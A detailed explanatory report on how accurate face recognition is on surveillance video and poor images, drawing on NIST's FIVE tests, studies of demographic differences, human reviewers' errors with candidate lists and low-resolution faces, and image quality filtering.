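In 2014, NIST announced the Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE), a test of whether software could find enrolled people in video and ignore everyone else. NIST ran 36 prototype programs from 16 commercial suppliers on 109 hours of footage and searched galleries of up to 48,000 people. The more accurate programs identified between about 60% and over 99% of people, depending on the scene. The results came out in March 2017, but the suppliers had delivered their software in December 2015, so the figures are of little use for judging current products.

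NIST knew the identities of some people in each recording, called them actors, and measured misses on them. The number of passers-by was unknown, so NIST counted false positives but could not compute a false positive identification rate (FPIR).

*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) gives miss rates for each scene. The figures below are for four of the better suppliers, with small galleries and no threshold. A miss means the right person did not rank first.

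| Scene | Camera | NEC | Eyedea | 3M Cogent | Toshiba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | Webcam | 1% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Aircraft loading bridge | Professional | 6% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Luggage rack | Webcam | 12% | 24% | 25% | 32% |
| Sports arena | Consumer | 14% | 23% | 39% | 44% |
| Concourse, first set | Professional | 15% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| Concourse, second set | Professional | 13% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
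| Television and press footage | Professional | 42% | 49% | 60% | 53% |

The boarding gate had an ordinary webcam but gave the best results, because people walked straight towards it one at a time. The distance between their eyes averaged 20 pixels at its smallest and 55 at its largest, well below the 120 pixels that the passport photograph standard requires. Frontal faces of moderate size were therefore enough for good results.

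The television and press footage produced the worst results even though it had the best lighting and focus. It showed celebrities with their heads turned in all directions, and the gallery photographs were just as varied. When NIST built the gallery from other videos of the same celebrities, NEC's miss rate fell from 42% to 6%, because a video is more likely than a single photograph to include a matching head angle.

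NIST considered the luggage-rack webcams the closest match to cameras in banks and convenience stores, which record events but aren't set up for face recognition. The pictures were low-resolution and taken from a steep downward angle. NEC's program made fewer than half as many errors on them as most rivals, and the choice of program mattered much more than on the first concourse set.

### Cameras, queues and thresholds

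Grother and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. The next table shows miss rates before and after four such changes for the best program and for one that was more sensitive to conditions. The rows come from separate comparisons, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Change | NEC | 3M Cogent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the camera from 2.44 to 1.83 metres | 15% → 13% | 63% → 43% |
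| Making walkers wait in a queue | 17% → 9% | 53% → 23% |
| Adding an audio-video display to attract their attention | 26% → 10% | 53% → 20% |
| Combining three cameras instead of using the ceiling one | 26% → 16% | 53% → 41% |

All four changes make it more likely that at least one frame shows the face from the front. Showing walkers a live picture of themselves worked less well as a lure, because people waved and pulled faces at it. No program can help with someone who walks through in a peaked cap looking at a phone, and NIST expected some people in any crowd to do that.

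Repeated sightings helped most. In the sports arena, NEC's algorithm missed actors in 14% of their appearances in front of one low camera, but over several hours it missed only 2% of actors altogether. This helps an investigator working backwards from an event, but it is of little use to a shop, which needs to identify a known thief while the thief is still there.

Gallery size and threshold also had large effects. The concourse recordings ran for about 20 hours, and NIST set the threshold to allow ten false positives in that time. The most accurate program reported more than 17,000 faces, so ten false positives amounted to about one per 1,700 faces.

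| NEC, concourse | 480 people in gallery | 4,800 | 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with the threshold | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Missed at first rank, no threshold | 14% | 16% | 26% |

Longer candidate lists barely helped. With 48,000 people in the gallery, the two best programs failed to rank 26% of actors first and left about 24% out of the top 20. So if an image is too poor for a program to rank the right person first, reading further down the list mostly adds wrong candidates.

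NIST ranked the choice of program as the strongest influence on accuracy, followed by camera placement, the tolerable rate of false positives and how fast people walked. The type and number of cameras ranked last. With professional ceiling cameras, miss rates ranged from 20% to over 90%, even among programs from experienced developers.

### The test reopened

NIST reopened the evaluation in 2024. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the new material, which includes low-resolution and heavily compressed video, outdoor scenes in directional light, footage shot from 300 metres or more away, and steep views from raised platforms. Eleven developers submitted 31 programs. This time NIST had recordings with a known number of people in them, so it could compute a proper FPIR.

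NIST also ran the new programs on the old scenes. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the best miss rate for each generation of programs at the same limit on false positives.

| Scene | Gallery | False positives allowed | Best 2015 | Best 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
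| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television and press footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The cameras and the people did not change, so all the improvement came from the software. The luggage-rack result is the most relevant to police work, because the best program now worked despite low resolution and a high camera. The zeros are rounded, and that set has only 48 minutes of video and about 375 actors. Turned heads remain the hardest problem, and one in five celebrities were still missed.

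These programs also had an advantage over many police searches, in which a detective uploads only one saved still. NIST gave the programs the whole clip, so they could pick the sharpest frames or combine many. A program scored a hit if it recognised the person at any point in the clip.

For the long-range footage, NIST filmed cooperative people through long lenses and searched a gallery of 48,000 at an FPIR of 1%. At these distances, pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts and make the face shimmer. Programs could still recognise people at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but accuracy dropped significantly at 650 metres and beyond. NIST also used recordings from pole-mounted cameras and drones, some more than a kilometre away, with galleries averaging 559 people.

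These figures come from slides that Hom and colleagues presented at a NIST conference in April 2025. NIST first planned to publish the full report in late 2024 or early 2025, then postponed it to mid-2025, according to the slides. The test's web page still showed no report in May 2026. It is also unclear whether the video test will continue. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) lists a permanent version as "TBD", although Klare argued at the same conference that one was badly needed because accuracy is improving fastest on this kind of image.

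### Tiny faces that match strangers

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, blur and resolution within which face recognition should work. In the slides, the head may be turned, or tilted up or down, by no more than five degrees. Good programs now succeed far outside these limits, but some fail there in an unexpected way.

In one of Grother's examples, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score when compared with a 142 by 142 pixel image of a different person. Grother also shows that as the head turns away from the camera, the software misses more true pairs and accepts more false ones at the same threshold.

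This qualifies the laboratory finding that a strict threshold produces hardly any false matches on poor images. That finding holds for the freely available programs the university teams ran and the kinds of damage they applied. A commercial program may instead rate very small or strongly turned faces as similar to one another, much as networks do with pictures that contain no visible face. Grother advises keeping such images out of the network. An agency cannot assume that its threshold will protect people from false matches when the probe is tiny, unless someone has tested its own program on faces of that size.

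### Differences between groups

Error rates differ between demographic groups even when the photographs are good. Grother's 2026 slides include results for a recent one-to-one program from the vendor Innovatrics, run at a single threshold on application photographs of men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries of birth. The last column uses the formula for gallery size to convert these rates into the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of 1,000 men from the same country.

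| Both men born in | False match rate | Chance of a false match among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4% |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 24% |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 46% |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 48% |

An agency would use a stricter threshold for a search, so the percentages overstate how often a well-run system would make false matches. More important is the ratio between groups, since at this threshold the software falsely matches two young Ghanaian men about 15 times as often as two young Polish men. It falsely matches a Pole with a Ghanaian at most about once in a million comparisons, so the chance of a false match depends on who is in the gallery.

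NIST's main study of demographic differences, from December 2019, found that false positives generally differed between groups much more than misses did across many programs. With good photographs, false positive rates were generally highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had more false positives than men. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. NIST's *Annex 17* (2019), a supplement to that study, plots the scores of Asian, Black and white men and women in galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people.

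Misses depended more on how the picture was taken. In mugshots with standard lighting, Black and white people had the lowest miss rates. In poorer pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others. Exposure is a likely reason, because a camera that sets its exposure for the whole of a bright scene records dark skin in only a few shades of near-black, and the shape of the face almost disappears. Better lighting or a camera that measures light on the face can correct this.

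Better cameras won't remove the difference in false positives, because it also appears in good photographs. Reducing it takes different training, a stricter threshold or a smaller gallery. When the image is a dark surveillance still of a Black suspect, the poor exposure makes the software more likely to miss the right man, and if the gallery holds many other Black men, a stranger is also more likely to get a high score.

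### Do the benchmarks overstate accuracy in the field?

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that test images are much cleaner than surveillance footage. They note that webcam pictures make up 14% of NIST's set, but think even these fall far short of conditions such as rain, crowds and half-hidden faces. They add that test galleries stop at 12 million people, while some services search hundreds of millions, and that test sets do not represent the people whom police scan. For example, they point out that the National Physical Laboratory's data on volunteers leave out children under 12.

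The main reply is that the software has improved greatly. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 program from Cogent gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach. Two programs from 2024 and 2025 gave it scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach. In Grother's one-to-one results, false rejections fell from 28% to under 0.2% over successive submissions, at a false match rate of one in a million.

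Grother also enrolled a personal portrait from 2004 in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. In 2026 ten programs ranked the portrait first when searching with photographs that included a full side view and a head tilted by 55 degrees. A few pictures remained difficult. In one search the portrait was not among the top 50 candidates, and in another only one program found it, at rank 15. The photographs are all of one person, so the results illustrate progress but do not measure it.

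The reply rebuts anyone who still quotes the 2017 figures as typical. The Oxford article also leaves out NIST's video tests, which use the kind of footage it says is missing. In those tests, the best programs now miss few people at a gate, a luggage rack or a busy concourse.

The best program missed 0.07% of people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, while the best on the concourse missed 5% with a gallery of 48,000. The miss rate was about 70 times as high in a gallery 1/250 the size, although the two tests set different limits on false positives. The mugshot figure measures a different task from searching with a still from a ceiling camera, so the critics are right to object when a police force quotes it for such a search.

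The concourse figure is probably better than an agency would achieve. Hom and colleagues picked the best program for each scene after seeing the results, whereas an agency has to buy one in advance and may keep it for years. Grother lists the continued use of old programs as a risk. The actors also all had usable photographs in the gallery, which may not be true of a wanted person.

Researchers who build long-range systems worry about the same gap. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes an "increasingly common problem of target performance mismatch" to the abundance of research data. This mismatch means that a system performs differently on its real task than in development. To address it, the researchers designed tests around particular missions, and they ran five systems on video from up to 500 metres away and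 from angles of up to 30 degrees.

The 2017 report had already recommended field tests to calibrate a system where it will run, small and curated galleries, and a deliberate choice of cameras. A live system can meet these conditions because its operator chooses the watchlist and camera position, but a retrospective search usually meets none of them. The camera was installed for another purpose, the gallery may hold millions of people, and the only image may be a single still. Neither round of FIVE included this combination.

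## Human reviewers and low-resolution faces

Agencies usually respond to doubts about poor images by pointing out that a person reviews the candidate list before police act on it. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of North American police chiefs, calls this step "arguably the most important" in the process. The review protects an innocent person only if the reviewer can tell two similar faces apart in the image without relying on the software.

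### How small a face people can recognise

Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, tested 100 untrained university students and employees on 320 pairs of mugshots of Black and white men. One picture in each pair was sharp, with about 100 pixels between the eyes. The team shrank the other until the eyes were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it to match the size of the first. At each resolution, 32 pairs showed the same man in two photographs and 32 showed different men. To imitate the output of a search, the team chose hard pairs, meaning different men whom ArcFace scored as alike and photographs of the same man that it scored as unlike.

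Participants had 15 seconds to judge each pair and answered no, probably not, unsure, probably yes or yes. Running out of time counted as unsure. The first three columns of results in the table give the share of correct answers. Certainty is 1 for a firm yes or no, 0.5 for a "probably" and 0 for "unsure". The last column shows ArcFace's accuracy on the same pairs, at a threshold at which it wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

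| Pixels between the eyes | People, all pairs | People, same man | People, different men | Certainty | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Tossing a coin would score 50%, but the scoring seems to count "unsure" as a wrong answer, so people could score below 50% without doing worse than chance. Based on the certainty figures, at most 29.3% of answers at 5 pixels can have been "unsure". At least 70.7% were therefore decisions, and at most 51% of those were right, so people were guessing. At 10 pixels, the same calculation puts accuracy between 51% and 66%, so people may still have a little ability at that size.

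The risk to an innocent man depends on how often reviewers mistake a lookalike for the same person. Participants accepted at least 11% of the pairs of different men as matches at 30 pixels, 20% at 10 pixels and 29% at 5 pixels. Their certainty barely changed between 30 and 10 pixels. They spent less time on the smallest faces, 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8, probably because there was less to examine.

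When the eyes, nose and mouth are blurred, people fall back on hair, ears and the outline of the head. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test in which 80 people comparing photographs with compressed security footage relied on these features, especially for people with darker skin. Hair is a poor guide, and in an experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man they had just studied because his hairstyle was different.

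The experiment does not establish a clear minimum face size. Untrained people also scored 66% on the Kent Face Matching Test, which uses hard pairs of fairly good photographs, so most of the errors at 30 pixels may come from the choice of pairs. Low resolution itself seems to become the problem somewhere between 20 and 15 pixels. By 10 pixels, a reviewer's agreement adds almost nothing to the software's result, and a camera whose view is ten metres wide records faces at about 12. The experiment's figures are optimistic because the team shrank clean mugshots instead of using real camera images. US forensic guidance recommends 64 to 128 pixels for the software, far more than any face in this test had.

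At 10 pixels, ArcFace was still right on 95% of the pairs, while people were close to guessing. A reviewer checking a result at that size is therefore much less able to judge it than the program is. At 5 pixels ArcFace failed too, accepting 21 of the 32 pairs of different men but only six of the 32 pairs of the same man. These false matches resemble Grother's example of a tiny face that matched a stranger. They contradict the laboratory searches in which a fixed threshold produced no false matches on tiny faces, but 32 hand-picked pairs are too few to settle the question.

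### Why a candidate list is harder than a pair of photographs

Two strangers picked at random usually differ in some obvious way, such as age or the shape of the jaw. A search removes those easy cases and shows the reviewer the gallery faces that most resemble the probe.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built candidate lists from Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, a commercial program searched more than a million pictures and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's own earlier photograph, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. Students had to find the applicant or say the applicant was absent. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults and 39.0% of those for children, whereas answering "absent" every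 time would have scored 50%.

In an older experiment, people who looked for a face among ten others were wrong 30% of the time. Those photographs were taken only minutes apart, which explains part of the gap between that error rate and the one White and colleagues found. But ageing cannot explain the mistakes on lists that did not contain the applicant, which they attribute to how well the software finds lookalikes in a huge database.

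*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how the difficulty of spotting a false match grows with the software's score. In the experiment, 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of good, frontal photographs. Three pairs showed one person, and nine showed two people whom a commercial program had scored as alike. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false pairs that would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and 21% of those that would pass a stricter threshold, with a rate of one in a million to one in 100,000. They also rejected a third of the genuine pairs.

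A strict threshold is still worth having. In a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 fall in the easier band and about nine in the harder one. If reviewers accepted the same shares as these volunteers, they would accept 77 false matches in the easier band and two in the harder one. But an agency can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same proportion of the software's mistakes at every threshold, because the mistakes that remain under a strict threshold are the most convincing.

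The result is also relevant to candidate lists that have no threshold. In a gallery of a million strangers, about ten will reach a score that only one in 100,000 comparisons between different people reaches. The top ten strangers on the list are therefore about as hard to reject as the hardest pairs in this experiment, and US police search galleries many times larger. When the probe is blurred, the reviewer also has less detail to help reject them.

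Edakoth and colleagues used four programs of similar accuracy, and volunteers accepted nearly twice the share of false matches from one as from another. NIST's benchmarks do not measure this, so a force that buys by benchmark alone could choose a program whose errors its staff are bad at spotting. Better software can also make the reviewer's work harder. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and others in which examiners found the right person less often, and rejected wrong lists less often, when the lists came from newer programs.

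Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 images led to more false alarms, fewer correct picks and lower confidence than shorter lists did, among experienced reviewers as well as novices. In the Robert Williams case, the analyst wrongly picked Williams, who was ninth on the list.

In the United States, police may then put the chosen face into a photo line-up and show it to a witness. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants learn a man's face from photographs and then look for him among six pictures shown one at a time. In most line-ups he was absent, replaced by the closest stranger that ArcFace could find in a gallery. Participants picked that stranger in 8% of line-ups when the gallery held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000. When they picked anyone, their average confidence out of 10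 was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 respectively. Wrong picks clearly increased with the larger galleries, but the evidence for a rise in confidence is weak. A witness who picks the same man as the software has not independently confirmed the match, since the software selected him because he resembles the person the witness saw.

### What training and natural ability add

White and colleagues gave the same kind of list to staff of the Australian Passport Office, allowing 18 seconds per list. The 24 review officers, who check about 60 lists a day, were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. The officers' length of service, which ranged from two months to 26 years, made no difference to their accuracy. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test in which passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them.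 They still accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

The seven facial examiners at the same office did much better, at 69.1%. Examiners are specialists who compare faces in detail in suspected fraud cases, and some testify in court. They missed the right person as often as everyone else but picked a wrong person much less often, the error that matters more to a suspect. Nobody knows how much of this came from training. The office did not select examiners by a formal test, but people who were good at the work may have stayed in it, and examiners also discuss cases and hear about their mistakes.

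Some people reach this level without training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares students and examiners with seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

| Test | Students | Examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person or not, in pairs | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Candidate lists of eight | 46% | 69% | 76% |

The groups are too small to show whether the examiners or the super-recognisers are more accurate. All three groups did much worse on the lists than on the pairs, and even the best group was wrong on about a quarter of the lists. Since accuracy among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, White and colleagues recommend that agencies choose reviewers by testing them. Testing looks more useful than a short course, because researchers have found only small and inconsistent benefits from training.

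### Examiners when the picture gets worse

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these experiments used untrained people in a hurry. In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (Phillips, White and colleagues, 2015), trained examiners beat students and other controls on every test, and their lead was greatest when they had longer to look. But David White, a psychologist who worked on the study, told his university (UNSW, 2015) that the photos were taken with high-resolution cameras in favourable light and showed people looking straight at the lens, which people in surveillance stills often are not.

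Norell, Läthén and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Image Quality and Forensic Expertise in Facial Image Comparisons*, used surveillance footage at three levels of quality. According to figures quoted by Merino and colleagues, the 17 forensic experts were right on 94–99% of the best images and 45–54% of the worst. Unlike the 50 students, the experts became more cautious as quality fell. An expert who reports "weak support" from a poor image does less harm than a confident novice, provided the detective reading the report notices the wording.

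In *Prioritising quality*, Bacci, Briers and Steyn (2024) looked back at 400 comparisons made under forensic guidelines, which require the analyst to describe the face feature by feature. Each comparison was between one picture and ten standard photographs. The rows run from highest to lowest quality.

| Source of the picture | Right person found | Wrong person picked | Right person missed | Correctly found no match | No conclusion |
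|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 92.0% | 0% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| CCTV at eye level | 91.6% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Standard CCTV on the ceiling | 71.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Analogue CCTV on the ceiling | 20.8% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 4.6% | 7.7% |

With the worst images, the method mostly failed to identify people. It picked the wrong person most often with the ordinary ceiling camera, whose pictures showed enough of a face to support a conclusion, but not a reliable one. Those faces were also dark, with nearly a third of their pixels close to black. Moving the camera to eye level almost eliminated these errors, and lower cameras also helped the software in NIST's tests.

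The researchers later graded every picture on a six-point quality scale, and all 130 analogue images received the lowest grade, defined as completely insufficient for comparison. The original analysis was inconclusive for only ten of them, so training did not reliably lead reviewers to withhold judgment when a picture was useless.

### Scores, labels and criminal records

Many search systems show the reviewer a similarity score beside each candidate, and some add personal details such as past arrests. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both on 149 adults recruited online. The probes were real surveillance images of suspects. Each was shown with three candidates, lookalikes from the internet who were all presumably innocent.

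In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the top score as most similar to the probe (4.21) and the face with the lowest as least similar (3.20), but each face got about a third of the final picks, whatever its score. In the other task, the researchers randomly labelled the candidates with a criminal record for similar offences, a prison term that covered the date of the crime, or military service. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the criminal record. The first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, so race may explain some of the difference between the results.

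A score thus changed what people saw but not whom they picked, at least among three faces that didn't look much like the probe. In any case, 74% of participants picked an innocent man in the first task and 57% did in the second. The participants were untrained, but so are many real users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

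Position on the list can matter too. In a similar experiment with fingerprints, researchers shuffled the computer's ranking, and examiners still spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

A plain "same person" label influences people more than a score does. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which people followed the labels of an invented program despite being told to ignore them. As the title states, people also rely on the software more when hurried. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the answers of a real, highly accurate program. Those who saw a yes-or-no answer leaned towards "match" and became over-confident on difficult pairs, compared with those who saw the score.

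Face recognition software influences people more when they can't see the face well. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people's accuracy was about 80% on uncovered faces and 63–70% when a mask hid part of the face, and the software's decisions influenced them more when the face was masked. Nobody seems to have run the same test on low-resolution faces. Blur seems likely to have the same effect, in which case the software would influence reviewers most on the images for which agencies most need an independent check.

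### Combining two judgements

Supporters of human review often cite a 2018 experiment in which people and software did better together. Phillips and others gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to examiners, super-recognisers, students and several programs. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that individual accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100% within the groups, and that pooling several examiners' answers raised accuracy and narrowed the spread. Combining one examiner's answers with the best program's gave a perfect score, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018).

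In that design, the examiner and the program judged the same pairs separately, and the researchers merged the answers afterwards, so one could correct the other's mistakes. But in a police search, the reviewer sees only the faces that the software has already picked, usually in its order. The gain is smaller when people judge pairs with the program's answer in front of them. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people with such help still did worse than the program alone, because they missed its errors and overruled some of its correct decisions. No participant in the study by Mueller and colleagues equalled the program either.

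An agency could copy the conditions of the 2018 experiment more closely. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and personal details, shuffling the candidates, and having a second reviewer judge the match without knowing the first one's decision. They also suggest adding photographs of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had died before it. Choosing one of these is certainly a mistake, so the agency would learn its own error rate, which the experiments cannot measure. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that agencies pool independent judgements in practice.

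## Rejecting, enhancing and editing poor images before a search

Reviewers are bad at spotting false matches in small, blurred faces, so it matters a lot what an agency does with such an image before the search. It can reject the image, use software trained to cope with poor images, or alter the picture first. Rejecting images loses some correct matches, and altering them can add features the camera never recorded.

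### What a quality score predicts

A quality score is a number a program gives to a single face picture, before any comparison, to predict how well face recognition will work on it. The score can differ from how good the picture looks to a person, as the sunglasses experiment showed. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) treats the two as separate research problems.

The international standard for face image quality scores is ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025). It defines an overall unified quality score and many separate measures. According to iTeh Standards' summary, some of these concern the capture, such as sharpness, even lighting and compression damage, and others concern the person, such as open eyes, a closed mouth and an uncovered face. The separate measures are useful when someone can retake the picture. Yang (2025),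 in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives an example for passport photographs in which a measured head turn of 20 degrees produces the instruction to face forward.

OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is free software that implements the standard's algorithms. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security developed it as the reference implementation. Its unified score runs from 0 to 100, according to UNICEF's *python-ofiq*, a package for running the software.

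The unified score is based on MagFace (*Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes*, 2026), one of the programs from the blurred-mugshot experiment. MagFace learns to produce longer embeddings for faces that are easier to recognise. For example, the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but the second is ten times as long. Cosine similarity divides by length, so the two lists match perfectly, and length can indicate quality without affecting the match.

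The separate measures quantify how closely a picture meets the international rules for passport portraits, according to *OFIQ*, a question-and-answer sheet from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and migration databases. A still from a ceiling camera will therefore score badly on many of them, even if a modern program could recognise the face.

### The cost of refusing images

In an invented example, a police force searches for ten people who are all in its gallery, using a match threshold of 0.45.

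| Probe | Quality score | Similarity to own mugshot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0.74 | Found |
| B | 85 | 0.69 | Found |
| C | 78 | 0.41 | Missed |
| D | 70 | 0.66 | Found |
| E | 61 | 0.58 | Found |
| F | 52 | 0.55 | Found |
| G | 44 | 0.47 | Found |
| H | 35 | 0.39 | Missed |
| I | 27 | 0.49 | Found |
| J | 18 | 0.21 | Missed |

Probe C is a good image, but the mugshot is 15 years old. Probe I is a poor image that still matches. The force can now set a minimum quality score and refuse to search with any image that scores below it.

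| Minimum quality | Searches run | People found | Miss rate | Searches refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 22% | 1 |
| 40 | 7 | 6 | 14% | 3 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 8 |

The miss rate falls to zero, but the number of people found falls from seven to two. Rejecting images can never increase the number of people found unless someone takes a better picture. A passport office can ask for a new photo, which takes a few minutes, but a detective with a single still cannot continue the search if that image is rejected.

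How much refusing a poor image helps the detective depends on the kind of search. With a strict threshold, a search on probe J would return nobody anyway, so refusing it changes almost nothing. A search that returns a candidate list would produce a full list of strangers, and refusing J prevents a reviewer from picking one of them, which may well happen otherwise.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* measures how well image-quality programs choose which pictures to reject. NIST compares webcam pictures from border crossings with good application photographs of the same people. It sets the threshold so that 15 accurate face recognition programs together fail to match 1% of the true pairs, then discards the pictures that a quality program scored lowest and counts the failures again. If the quality program picked out exactly the images that fail, discarding 1% would leave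 no failures.

No program reaches that level. In 2022 a program from Rank One, now called ROC, cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.59% when NIST discarded the worst 1% of images, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*. In August 2025 the vendor Daon reached 0.30% with the worst 5% discarded, as the company reports in *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*. These rates are more revealing as numbers of images, starting from 10,000 true pairs of which 100 would fail.

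| Program | Images discarded | Would have failed | Would have matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank One, 2022 | 100 | about 42 | about 58 |
| Daon, 2025 | 500 | about 71 | about 429 |

At the 5% setting, the best program rejected about six usable pictures for every miss it prevented. This is worthwhile at an airport, where the traveller is still at the desk and can be photographed again. In a criminal investigation, it would mean giving up about six possible identifications to avoid one search that fails to find the right person.

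NIST also found that quality programs are better at identifying the worst pictures than moderately poor ones. According to Yang, the programs also did worse on pictures from airport kiosks, where pose and lighting vary more and the background is cluttered. Those pictures are still much better than most crime-scene stills. Progress has been slow, since programs submitted in 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories in September 2025, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports.

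The US Department of Homeland Security found OFIQ less useful. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* describes tests of the software with 16 commercial face recognition systems. The systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ had rated as very poor, and filtering by its score did not substantially reduce errors. A likely reason is that commercial systems have improved faster than the score meant to predict their failures. The researchers thought OFIQ might still help to choose the best of several pictures of the same person. A second version of OFIQ is due in 2027.

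Quality scores are also a weak protection against false matches. In a 2021 talk, Grother explained that most false matches arise because two people look alike, which happens with excellent pictures too. A quality filter could catch some others, which come from overexposed images or from tiny or unrecognisable faces that score highly against strangers. But it can't detect that someone in a clear photograph resembles another person in the gallery, so NIST judges quality programs only on misses.

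Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) warn in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* that a minimum quality score could reject pictures of some demographic groups more often than others, and they compare quality measures by sex and region of birth. Underexposure is an obvious concern, because cameras record dark skin badly in poor light. With a filter, some of the extra missed matches among Black people would become rejected pictures. This would cause them more delays at a border gate but could reduce wrong leads in a police search.

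### The Dubai Police study

*A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain from rejecting poor images than NIST has measured. The researchers filmed about 600 volunteers walking past a security camera. People then labelled faces in the frames as high quality if they were fully visible to the camera and low quality if they were partly hidden or turned away.

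The program finds the face, draws a box around it and locates five points, which are the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rescales each point's position to the box:

x′ = (x − left edge) / (right edge − left edge)

It does the same for height. If the box runs from pixel 100 to pixel 160 and the nose is at 130, x′ is 0.5, the middle of the face, as in a frontal view. A nose at 0.8 means a turned head. These ten numbers go to a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on whether the picture is good. The forest agreed with the human labels on 96.67% of test images. Rescaling removes the size of the face, so the program checks size separately, using the area of the box.

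The team then compared the frames with one good reference picture of each volunteer, using ArcFace and a threshold of 0.5.

| | All images | Only images that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the right person | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Right person rejected | 13.19% | 0.04% |

The paper's headline result is this 99.7% fall in false rejections, but it gives neither the share of images the filter discarded nor the false match rate. The share discarded can be estimated from the random forest's published accuracy figures, which are consistent with a test set of 90 images, 49 of them good. If that was the test set, the random forest passed 47 of the good images and one of the 41 poor ones, and discarded the other 42, or 47% of the set. If the filter discarded a similar share in the matching test, it discarded 47 of every 100 images to avoid at most 13 false rejections, so at least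 34 of the discarded images would have matched.

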